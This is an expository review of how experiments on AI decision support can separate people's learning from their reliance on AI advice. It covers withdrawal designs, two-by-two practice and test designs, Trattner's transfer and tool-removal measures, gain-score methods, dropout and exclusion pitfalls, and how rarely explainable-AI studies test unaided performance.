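# Telling learning from reliance in experiments on AI-assisted decisions

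## What learning and reliance mean when an AI helps someone decide

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Many such systems also give a reason for the answer, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) works on making their outputs understandable to users. Researchers commonly evaluate these systems by showing people a series of cases with the AI's help and counting their correct decisions. People often decide better with the help than they would alone, but this may be because they understand the cases better or because they adopted the AI's answers without learning anything. The difference matters when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

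Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed participants pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which contained more of some nutrient, such as fat. Each answer depended on one fact about food, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 20 pairs of meals with an AI that is right on 18 of them. Ana looks at the ingredients, reads the AI's reasons and makes up her own mind, and she misjudges two pairs. Ben copies every answer, including the AI's two errors. Both score 18 out of 20.

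On 20 new pairs without the AI, Ana will probably score about as well as before. Ben will guess and get about 10 right if he knows nothing about food. These numbers are invented, but in any such task, accuracy with the AI present does not distinguish a person who understands from one who copies. If Ana and the AI had both been right on all of the first 20 pairs, Ana's and Ben's answer sheets would have been identical.

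Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI's help is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does on comparable new cases without it. Trattner (2026) proposes formal quantities for both in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* and points out that the same system can improve judgments now and have a positive, null or negative effect on later independent judgment. Assisted performance alone does not show which of these later effects a system has.

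### Reliance and appropriate reliance

Reliance means adopting the AI's advice in one's own decision, whether or not the advice is right. It is a behaviour that an experimenter can count, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for keeping the two apart because attitudes predict behaviour only loosely. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. More recently, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = .425).

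Overreliance is adopting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is adopting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ben overrelied on the two pairs where the AI was wrong. Ana rejected the AI's answer on those two, but also on two pairs where it was right. Each of them therefore relied appropriately on 18 of the 20 pairs, the same number they answered correctly. The numbers match because, in a choice between two meals, people answer correctly exactly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. Scored this way, overall appropriate reliance is the same as accuracy. Only the breakdown of the errors, two of overreliance for Ben and two of underreliance for Ana, adds information.

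*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, which used different scoring schemes. Ten used the traditional scheme, which is based on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which also requires the person's answer before seeing the AI's advice. The table sets out the eight possible cases.

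| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Label using the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
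| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |

The last row shows why the first answer is useful. A person who already knew which meal had more fat, and whose answer the AI confirmed, counts as relying appropriately under the traditional scheme, although the advice may have played no part in the decision. In the top row, the scheme counts a mistake as overreliance even though the person had made it before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave both cases out because the person's first answer already matched the AI's advice.

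Even a carefully designed score can rise without any improvement in judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants did not get better at catching bad advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment also did not detect any difference in how much explanations led people to follow right advice and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than not, a person who becomes slightly more willing to follow all its advice will score higher.

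### Learning and performance during practice

Learning is a change in what a person can do unaided that was caused by earlier practice or instruction. A high unaided score does not prove that someone learned from the AI. Ana may have answered 18 questions correctly because of a nutrition course she took years ago.

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of research on memory and motor skills and distinguished learning from performance. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge, and performance as the temporary fluctuations that can be measured during practice or just after it. Either can improve without the other.

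Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment is the classic demonstration of learning without visible performance. They put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the group that had always received it, which showed that the rats had already been learning the maze without food.

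Performance can also improve without a matching gain in learning, and this case bears more directly on AI assistance. Practising the same thing repeatedly in one block usually improves performance in the short term, while spacing the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. Soderstrom and Bjork also report that people often learn most under the conditions in which they make the most errors during practice. People tend to take smooth performance during practice as a sign that they have learned. None of this research concerned AI advisers, but a recommendation on the screen is a very effective way to reduce errors during practice, so there is good reason not to take the reduction as evidence of learning.

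Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and transfer as being able to apply them in situations that differ from the training. If Ana can still use the avocado fact three weeks later, she has retained it. If she learned it from a salad and applies it to a sandwich she has never seen, she has transferred it. A person who remembers only that "the salad on the left" was the correct answer will get a repeat of that question right but fail on the sandwich. Trattner therefore insists that the later test use new cases. He also asks for a delay before the test, so that a brief after-effect of practice is not mistaken for a lasting change.

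Soderstrom and Bjork include durability in their definition of learning. Experiments with AI often test people within the same session. A gain on new cases in such a test is learning, but whether it lasts is unknown.

### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Education researchers have made a similar distinction about tools. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person later works without it. They called the latter a cognitive residue. With an abacus, for example, a skilled user calculates better while using it, but some users absorb the procedure so thoroughly that they later calculate better in their heads. In *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, Salomon (1998) similarly distinguished playing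 the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks from having a better sense of rhythm afterwards. Ben's work with the AI shows a large effect *with* it and no effect *of* it.

This distinction raises the question of whose ability is being measured. Salomon and colleagues describe a systemic view, in which one judges the joint output of person and machine, and an analytic view, in which one looks at what the person contributes. On the systemic view, Ana-plus-AI and Ben-plus-AI are equally good judges of meals. But Salomon and colleagues argue that when the machine is capable enough, the joint output no longer reveals the person's contribution. They imagined diagnostic systems so good that a novice doctor would do little more than handle the data, and noted that a system designed to improve diagnosis is not necessarily the best way to train a diagnostician.

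A serious objection to measuring what people can do without a tool is that it may not matter if the tool is always at hand. Nobody assesses writers by taking away their pencils. Researchers who discussed this objection to their own view in 1991 gave two replies. Intelligent technologies were far less common than pencil and paper, so people would often have to manage without them, and even if the tools became that common, many everyday problems and decisions would still require independent thought. The first reply is weaker now than it was in 1991, but the second still holds. There is also a reason that doesn't apply to pencils, which is that AI advice is sometimes wrong and somebody has to notice.

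They had mixed evidence on whether educational software leaves a residue. Some studies found skills that carried over to work without the computer, others found none, and in some only the stronger students benefited. They attributed much of the variation to how deliberately students attended to their work with the software. Because such attention rarely arises by itself in ordinary use, they suggested asking whether good design could produce a residue, rather than whether technology produces one.

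### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

"Understanding" the AI's help can mean more than one thing. Suppose the AI recommends the salad and explains that avocado is high in fat. Ana may learn a fact about food. She may also learn something about the AI, such as that it gives great weight to single ingredients. She can learn the fact about food without learning about the AI, and vice versa.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) made the distinction precise in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. For a case x, let f(x) be the correct answer and g(x) the AI's answer, and let z(x) be 1 if the AI is wrong and 0 if it is right. A person can understand each of these functions well or poorly. Researchers test knowledge of g by asking people to predict the AI's answer, or how it would change if some detail of the case changed. They test knowledge of z by checking whether people follow the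 AI when it is right and reject its answer when it is wrong. In the literature that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the most common measure of knowledge of f is people's accuracy when they can see the AI's answer.

That last practice causes difficulty because, in a choice between two meals, anyone who can see g(x) and knows z(x) can work out f(x) by keeping the AI's answer when z(x) is 0 and reversing it when z(x) is 1. Suppose Ben notices that the AI goes wrong only when the photograph is dark. He copies its answer on bright pictures, reverses it on dark ones and scores 20 out of 20. He has learned something useful about the AI, but he still knows nothing about fat and can only guess without the recommendation.

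Chen and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit on what people can learn from most machine explanations. These explanations come from the model itself and describe which features of a case drove its prediction. They may improve a person's grasp of g, but they cannot improve the person's grasp of f or z unless the person brings relevant intuitions. Ben can see from a highlighted ingredient what influenced the AI's prediction, but he needs some prior idea about food to judge whether it should have. In accompanying experiments, participants agreed with the AI more often when the researchers had removed everything from the task that participants could apply their intuitions to, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. Chen and colleagues count these results as support for their view, but not as a direct test of the theorem.

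The main analysis behind this result treats one case at a time and holds the person's understanding fixed, so it does not directly describe learning over many cases. It also covers only explanations that carry no information beyond the model's prediction. An explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" does carry more, because it states a fact about food that is true whatever the AI does, and a person can learn it as they would from a textbook. Much therefore depends on whether an explanation gives reasons why an answer is right or only describes how the AI reached it.

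### Following advice and learning from it

A person can rely on an AI's recommendations and still learn from them. Soderstrom and Bjork give a similar example from everyday life. A newcomer to a city takes the bus to work each day and leaves the route to the driver. After some weeks the passenger knows the route, although this only becomes apparent when they have to drive themselves. Likewise, a person choosing meals may accept the AI's recommendation every time, but read the reason with interest and learn more about fat. This is incidental learning, which happens as a by-product of doing a task, without any intention to study.

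Rejecting advice guarantees neither learning nor appropriate reliance. A person might overrule the AI because they dislike machines, pick the wrong meal and never look at the explanation. Another might overrule it correctly using something they have known since childhood, which is appropriate reliance without learning.

Whether people learn seems to depend on whether they have to work with the information. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* describes a study by Dey and colleagues that compared two navigation aids. Both showed people their position on a map, and one added arrows showing when and where to turn. People found their way equally well with either aid, but those without the arrows learned significantly more. This study gave Gajos and Mamykina the idea of showing the AI's explanation without its recommendation. In their meal task, people given only the explanation made better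 decisions and also learned.

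## How an experiment can separate learning from reliance

Gajos and Mamykina could tell that people had learned from the explanations because the researchers later tested them on the same food facts without the AI. In this setup, called a withdrawal design, people work with an AI and then take a test without it.

Without the second part, good assisted work is easily mistaken for learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies on ChatGPT and similar tools in education. The meta-analysis set out to measure effects on student learning but reported a large improvement in academic performance, about 0.7 standard deviations. Yan and colleagues think the improvement probably reflects how well students did on the task at the time, and they ask researchers to add tests of retention and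 transfer.

### The steps and what each one rules out

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI that recommends meals teaches people anything about food. She starts with a pre-test, in which everyone judges some pairs of meals without help. This lets her account for what people already know, such as what Ana remembers from her nutrition course. Judging meals is also practice, so people may learn from the pre-test itself. Gajos and Mamykina limited this effect by telling participants only whether each pre-test answer was correct. Earlier work with the same quiz suggested that people learn as little from such feedback as from none.

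The researcher then assigns people at random either to practise with the AI or to do something else, such as judging the same pairs alone. If people chose their group, those who picked the AI might be keener than the others, or worse at the task. The second group shows how much people improve just by practising and taking tests. Without it, the researcher could not tell whether Ana's improvement had anything to do with the AI.

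During the assisted phase, the experimenter records how accurate people are with the AI's help and, if the AI makes mistakes, how often people adopt them. These records measure assisted performance and reliance, but not learning.

Next she removes the AI, so that Ben has nothing to copy, and gives everyone the same test on new cases. An unaided test can instead cover the task participants have already done. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), all participants answered follow-up questions without the AI after a workplace task. They explained the root cause of the problem as if their boss had asked, and answered two multiple-choice questions about a figure and a fact from the task. Their answers show what they understood and remembered of that problem, but not whether they could solve another one.

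The researcher also has to decide what else people may use during the test. Trattner points out that a test with ordinary web search and a test with no resources measure different abilities, even though neither allows the AI.

The last step is a later retest with more new cases to measure retention. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days as an example, and adds that a one-week test cannot establish effects that last for months. Taking the first test may help people remember, so the retest measures what remains after the practice and the first test together. To measure the effect of practice alone, a researcher can omit the first test for a randomly chosen part of each group.

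Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, followed nearly all of these steps. They gave 211 undergraduates a five-question pre-test on an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and then up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay. They allowed AI tools in one randomly chosen group and forbade them in the other. Everyone then took a test without any help, and about a week later took a second test and wrote a second essay, again without help. The researchers had not announced the later tests, and only 5% of the students reported looking anything up in between. If students had known about the tests, some might have studied during the week, and the retest would also have measured what they learned from that studying.

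### Crossing practice with the test

The design so far shows what people can do without the AI. To also measure how much the AI helps during the test, a researcher can let half of each group use it then. The resulting four groups differ in whether they had the AI in practice and whether they have it at the test. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
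| Practice without AI | 60% | 85% |
| Practice with AI | 68% | 89% |

The left-hand column shows learning. People who practised with the AI score 68% without it, against 60% for those who practised alone, so the AI practice taught them 8 points more. Each row shows the current benefit of the tool, which is 25 points for people who practised alone and 21 points for people who practised with the AI. Both scores are higher in the bottom row, but the benefit is smaller because these people can do more on their own and need less help, so a shrinking benefit can be a good sign.

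The right-hand column is a poor measure of learning. The 4-point difference there could come from knowing more about food or from knowing when the AI goes wrong, as Ben did with his dark photographs. If everyone copied an AI that is right 87% of the time, both groups would score 87% whatever they had learned during practice.

Comparing opposite corners is worse still. People who had the AI throughout score 89%, and people who never had it score 60%. The 29-point difference combines 8 points of learning with the 21 points the tool adds at the test, and nobody could separate the two without the other two groups. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, used this two-by-two design with medical trainees in a hospital. They call the difference in the left-hand column the trainer effect and the difference in the top row the tool effect.

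### Trattner's two quantities

Trattner defines similar comparisons more exactly. His subject is people who use AI to check whether claims are true, but the definitions apply to other decisions as well. The first is the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE), which compares unaided performance after two kinds of practice:

ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = E[ Yᵢⱼ(c, q; τ, b) − Yᵢⱼ(k, q; τ, b) ]

Here c is the kind of practice under study, such as checking claims with an AI, and k is the comparison condition. Yᵢⱼ is 1 if person i would judge claim j correctly on the delayed test after that practice, and 0 if not. E is the average over the people and new claims the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

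The remaining symbols describe the test. The delay is τ, b is the set of resources other than the AI that people may use, and q is any tests and feedback between practice and the delayed test. The distance between the practised claims and the new ones is d. A near claim resembles the practised ones in subject and in the kind of evidence it requires, an intermediate claim has the same subject but requires different evidence, and a far claim requires the same strategy in another subject.

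No one can go through both kinds of practice for the first time, so we can't observe both terms for the same person. Random assignment solves this problem on average, because one group's results can stand in for what the other group would have done. The symbols also help explain why two studies may seem to contradict each other when one tested people after ten minutes on near claims and the other after two weeks on far ones.

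The second quantity is the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), which compares performance with and without the tool straight after practice:

TRC(c; π, b) = E[ Yᵢⱼ(c, H, 1; b) − Yᵢⱼ(c, H, 0; b) ]

Yᵢⱼ is now accuracy on an immediate test, again on new claims. The 1 means that the tool is available for that claim, and the 0 means that it is not. H is everything the person has experienced before that claim, including earlier claims with or without the tool. π is the researcher's rule for when the tool is available, and c and b mean the same as before. The average is over people, claims and the histories that the rule produces.

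TRC is the difference between people's scores with the tool and without it, and despite its name, it does not measure lost skill or dependence on the tool. People who score 90% with the tool and 70% without it have a TRC of 20 points, and so do people who score 75% and 55%, although the first group does much better without the tool. Trattner therefore recommends reporting both scores along with the difference.

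The researcher must also randomize when the tool is available. Trattner illustrates this with a study of 552 American adults who checked health claims. The two groups that had practised with an AI had its help for the first four claims of the immediate test but not for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. Trattner does not accept these drops of 19.4 and 27.7 points as estimates of TRC, because the unaided claims always came last, when people may have been more tired or more practised.

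### Why the verdict depends on the comparator

Trattner gives a hypothetical example with three groups. One practises checking claims with an AI, another practises on similar claims without it, and the third spends the same time on something unrelated. On a later test without AI, the groups score 70%, 70% and 60%, respectively. Right after practice, having the tool adds 20 points to the AI group's score.

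Compared with active practice, the ETE is 70 − 70 = 0 points. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan", in which the tool adds 20 points while people have it, but they later perform only as well as if they had practised alone. Compared with no practice, the ETE is 70 − 60 = 10 points. Two researchers studying the same people could therefore both be correct if one reported that AI practice brings no learning advantage and the other that it raises unaided accuracy by 10 points.

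Both groups that practised scored 10 points higher than the group that did not, so the AI group did learn something, despite the result of the first comparison. If active practice had instead produced 75%, the ETE against it would be −5 points, but the AI group would still have scored 10 points higher than the group with no practice. They would have learned, though less than they would have with active practice. A negative ETE against active practice therefore does not prove that the AI made anyone worse than they were before.

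The right comparison group depends on what people would do without the AI. Doctors who would otherwise read the scans themselves should be compared with doctors who practice unaided, while people who would otherwise never check a claim should be compared with people who get no practice. Even a group with no practice may learn a little from taking the same tests as everyone else.

Practice without AI can also mean several things. Gajos and Mamykina tested two versions, one in which people learned only whether their answer was correct and another in which they also read the explanation afterwards. Contractor and Reyes note that other studies have compared AI with active-learning lessons, human tutors or note-taking. It would be impressive if people learned as much with AI as with a good human tutor, but disappointing if they learned no more than a group that did nothing.

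Many studies let people decide how long to work, so a group with AI may learn less simply because it finishes early. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit because they wanted to know how much students learn in a given amount of time. For an employer who expects staff to use the AI to save time, however, the shorter practice is part of the AI's effect, and a study that equalises time would not measure it.

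### Two ways of scoring the gain

The researcher still has to turn the scores before and after practice into a measure of learning. Simple subtraction makes it hard to compare people with different starting scores, because someone who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while someone who starts at 40% can gain 60. In physics education, Hake proposed dividing the gain by the largest possible gain. In his example in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class rises from 44% to 63%, gaining 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalized gain is about 0.34.

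This formula works badly for individuals whose scores fall. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, explain that a student who starts with a perfect score and then makes any mistake gets a value of minus infinity. Marx and Cummings therefore proposed normalized change, which Gajos and Mamykina used. With scores written as proportions between 0 and 1, there are three cases:

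- If the score rises, c = (post − pre) / (1 − pre).
- If the score falls, c = (post − pre) / pre.
- If the score stays the same, c = 0.

This c is the change score and is unrelated to Trattner's c. Suppose Ana goes from 6 correct answers out of 8 to 7. She gains one of a possible two answers, so her normalized change is 0.5. Ben goes from 2 to 5, gaining three of a possible six, so he also gets 0.5 even though he gained more answers. Someone who falls from 7 to 6 gets −1/7, or about −0.14, whereas Hake's formula would give −1.

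Normalized change can be positive even when nobody has learned anything. Imagine a person who always has a 75% chance of answering correctly and takes two tests of two questions each. Her score will rise by luck as often as it falls. But going from one correct answer to two counts as +1, while going from two to one counts as only −0.5. The average normalized change over many such people is about 0.09. Gajos and Mamykina split eight food facts among three conditions, so each person had only two or three questions per condition in each phase. Comparing scores between conditions is still informative, since the same distortion affects all of them, but a positive score alone is weak evidence of learning.

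The other common method, analysis of covariance, compares post-test scores after adjusting them for pre-test scores. It estimates how much higher people tend to score on the post-test for each extra point on the pre-test, then compares the groups as if they had the same average pre-test score.

Suppose one group's average score rises from 40% on the pre-test to 64% on the post-test, and another's rises from 60% to 74%. Suppose also that each extra point on the pre-test is associated with an extra half point on the post-test. Adjusting both groups to a starting score of 50% adds 5 points to the first group's post-test score and subtracts 5 from the second's, so both score 69% and there is no difference between them. Normalized change puts the first group ahead, with 24/60 = 0.40 against 14/40 = 0.35 for the second.

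The two methods also give different results in practice. *Post-Lecture Interactive Environments for Conceptual Learning* (2026) compared a mixed-reality lesson with one that used a physical engineering kit. The adjusted post-test scores were similar, but the normalized gains were 0.57 for the mixed-reality group and 0.16 for the kit group. The kit group had started somewhat higher and had less room to improve, and the paper used the adjusted comparison as its main result. The mixed-reality group had only eight people, so neither result is strong evidence about the lessons.

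Researchers disagree about how gain scores are biased. Nissen and colleagues analysed the scores of 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain favoured groups that started high, whereas Marx and Cummings had found that it favoured students who started low. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a reply by Coletta and colleagues, who argue that the apparent bias may arise because such analyses leave out other influences on learning, such as reasoning ability. In a randomized experiment, the groups usually start at about the same level, so the choice of score matters less. If they differ, the adjusted score is safer because it estimates the relation between the two tests from the data, while normalized change fixes it in advance.

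### What can still go wrong

If the post-test is harder than the pre-test, people can learn a good deal and still show no improvement. Gajos and Mamykina wrote three questions for each food fact and shuffled them, so that a question on one person's pre-test could appear on another's post-test. In the health-claims study, each phase had its own fixed set of claims, and Trattner concludes that one cannot tell how much anyone learned from the change between phases. One can still compare the groups with each other, because they took the same tests.

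Another problem arises when only one group gets feedback. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people found out whether they were right when they answered alone, but not when the AI helped them. The version without AI that taught the most gave the same explanations as the AI, but only after people had answered, when it also told them whether they were right. People may have learned more from this version because of the feedback, because the explanation came later, or, as Gajos and Mamykina suggest, because they thought the explanation came from human experts. An experiment that changes all of these things together cannot show which one mattered.

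The AI in those experiments was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be. Overreliance therefore could not be observed, because participants never received wrong advice. Gajos and Mamykina see this as a strength where people failed to learn, because even perfect information had not helped them. Where people did learn, it is unclear what would happen with an AI that makes mistakes. A false explanation might teach them something false, or a visible error might make them read the next explanation more carefully. Trattner recommends varying the correctness of the advice independently of the difficulty of the case, because if an AI errs only on hard cases, it is difficult to separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of difficulty.

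People may also stop trying once the AI is gone. Someone who has just had an assistant may find the work tedious without it, answer carelessly, and score lower than someone who never had one, even if they know just as much. One remedy is to pay for correct answers in the unaided test, as *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* did for everyone. Contractor and Reyes gave a lottery ticket for each correct answer. Recording how long people spend on each question and how many give up also helps. Payment may not remove the problem entirely, and time alone does not show how hard someone is thinking.

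Some participants may secretly use another AI, especially in online studies, where the researcher cannot see what else is on the screen. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes uses that range from translating the instructions to handing the whole study to a program that operates the browser. Classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports gave different estimates of how common this is. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that such submissions are rare but routinely pass approval.

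Even rare cheating can matter if one group does it more than the other. If people who have grown used to an AI use another AI during the unaided test, their reliance will look like learning. If people in the comparison group use an AI during practice, the two groups become more alike, which may hide a real difference.

Contractor and Reyes estimated the size of such an effect, although they tested students in a room with two proctors. On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often, by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors and 9.6 points according to the students. Rule-breakers also scored higher, and the researchers calculated that rule-breaking accounted for 1.2 to 1.6 points, or about a fifth, of the AI group's 7.2-point advantage. They found no violations in the second session, so its results are easier to trust on this point.

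Dropout threatens any study with a later retest. In the health-claims study, 474 of the 552 participants came back. Contractor and Reyes, who paid students $5 for one session and $50 for both, got 97% of them to return. Who leaves matters most. Suppose that half of each group would score 80% on the retest and half would score 50%, so that both groups would average 65%. If 20 of 100 people leave the AI group and all of them are weak, those who remain average almost 69%. If 10 strong and 10 weak people leave the other group, its average stays at 65%. Both groups then have the same return rate, but the AI group shows a false gain of nearly 4 points. This is why Trattner does not accept similar return rates as proof that dropout did no harm, and asks researchers to show how their conclusions would change under different assumptions about the people who left.

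Researchers can create the same problem by excluding people after practice begins. A common rule is to remove anyone who answers very fast. Copying a recommendation is quick, so this rule may remove many people like Ben from the AI group and hardly anyone from the other group. The remaining AI users will look like better learners than the AI group as a whole. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the immediate effect depended on who was excluded. It was 0.28 standard deviations with everyone included, 0.24 without the students whom the proctors had caught, and 0.15 without those who admitted to breaking the rules. None of these exclusions is obviously the right one, so it makes sense to choose the rule in advance and also report the result for everyone.

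Comparing people by how they used the AI raises a similar difficulty. In that experiment, only about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI chose to do so. Comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of the AI with whatever led some students to use it, so the main analysis compares everyone who had permission with everyone who did not.

Finally, a study may fail to find a statistically significant difference because it was too small or its results too variable, even if people learned something. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, a researcher has to say beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger. If the limit is 5 points either way, a 90% confidence interval from −2 to +3 points supports the claim, but one from −4 to +12 does not, because it is compatible with both no effect and a substantial gain.

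In Trattner's health-claims study, one AI group saw the AI's verdict first, and the other had to look at evidence and make an initial judgment before seeing it. On the delayed test, the evidence-first group's odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times those of the answer-first group (95% interval 0.62 to 1.002). The difference was not significant, but a test for equivalence within 5 percentage points was also inconclusive. Because the study had no group without practice, even a clear result would have shown only which design taught people more, not whether either taught them anything.

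## What explainable-AI studies measure, and why learning is rarely among it

An unaided test requires participants, and most research on explainable AI has none. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned something like a user evaluation or a human experiment. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

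The real share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and its terms did not include "user study", a common name for these experiments. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if the share were ten times as high, it would be only 7%. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods, gives a figure of about 20%, which hardly changed over those years.

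Tests with people vary in quality, too. In many of the 128 papers, researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an alternative with obvious mistakes in grammar or logic. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

### What the human studies measure

The main surveys of human studies do not count how many studies test people after withdrawing the AI, but two of them list the measures each paper used. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers experiments on AI-assisted decisions, mostly from conferences between 2018 and 2021. Its stated size is over 80 papers in one place and over 100 in another. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 papers with user studies of explanations. The figures below are counts of the references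 in the two surveys' tables, where a paper can appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Lai and colleagues | Rong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the decision task | 36 | 20 |
| Trust or reliance | 48 | 31 |
| Understanding of the model, tested | 22 | 25 |
| Understanding of the model, self-rated | 17 | 22 |
| Unaided performance after working with the AI | No category | No category |

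Of the 48 papers in the left-hand column that measured trust or reliance, 24 asked about trust and similar attitudes, 28 recorded reliance, and only four did both. Learning appears only once in Lai and colleagues' tables, as a self-rating in a study of a chatbot for COVID-19 diagnosis.

The tables show that learning is not a standard outcome in this research, but they do not give the share of studies that measured it. Five of the experiments that Lai and colleagues surveyed had a training phase, in which participants reviewed the AI's outputs or explanations before the main task. If any of these experiments then tested people without help, the result would probably appear under task performance.

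In both surveys, "understanding" means knowing how the AI works. Researchers most often test this by asking people to predict the AI's answers. A person could do well on such a test and still be unable to judge a meal without the AI.

Newer studies measure reliance more precisely. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed appeared between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis chose papers that measured appropriate reliance, so these proportions do not describe explainable-AI research in general. They note that few studies track how reliance develops over time.

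### A typical experiment

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined whether participants had opportunities to learn in 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice, made about 30 decisions and never found out which ones were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answers in at least some conditions. Three of those 10 reported how participants' use of the AI changed from trial to trial, and the rest reported only an average.

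An average score can hide improvement. Someone who judges 6 of the first 10 meals correctly, 7 of the next 10 and 8 of the last 10 finishes with 21 out of 30, the same total as someone who gets 7 right in every block of ten. Trial-by-trial scores would reveal the improvement, but not whether the person had learned about food or about the AI, because the AI's advice was on the screen throughout.

In one experiment covered by Lai and colleagues' survey, Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think. Participants judged meals with suggestions from a simulated AI, which picked out the food with the most calories and proposed a replacement. The researchers tried delaying the suggestion by 30 seconds, showing it only on request, and asking for the participant's own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list such interventions, called cognitive forcing, among those that have improved appropriate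 reliance.

The measures in that experiment included overreliance, mental effort and how complex participants found the system. A participant who waits 30 seconds and then rejects a wrong suggestion may have learned something about calories during the session, may have already known it, or may distrust a system that takes so long to answer. Her rejection looks the same in each case. Testing participants on new meals without the AI, together with a pre-test and a comparison group, would help distinguish these explanations.

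More recent reliance scores also don't show whether people learned. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not help participants catch bad advice, but participants may still have learned facts from them that would help with later cases.

### Why researchers rarely test for learning

Explainable-AI studies rarely measure learning, partly for historical reasons. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes how research on trust in explainable AI grew out of earlier work on trust in automation. That earlier work drew on a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations. Operators could use an automated system too little or trust it too much, so researchers asked whether people's trust matched the system's actual performance.

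Many studies of explainable AI assumed that explanations would increase trust. In 2016, the inventors of LIME, a popular method that estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction, argued that explanations help persuade people to trust machine learning and use it effectively. They also showed that an explanation can reveal when a prediction should not be trusted, but Visser and colleagues think the field has paid too little attention to that use.

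The inheritance is a well-documented reason for the focus on trust, but it is less certain that it also kept studies from measuring learning. Rong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it did. They analysed the references of the 97 papers they reviewed and found few works on human cognition compared with works on algorithms. Researchers who rarely read the psychology of learning would be less likely to borrow its tests, but nobody has shown that this happened.

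Studies also commonly test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Rong and colleagues describe this as the goal of human-AI teaming, and Lai and colleagues found that researchers typically compare the team's accuracy with that of the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues call it "synergy" when the team outperforms both. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, teams on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

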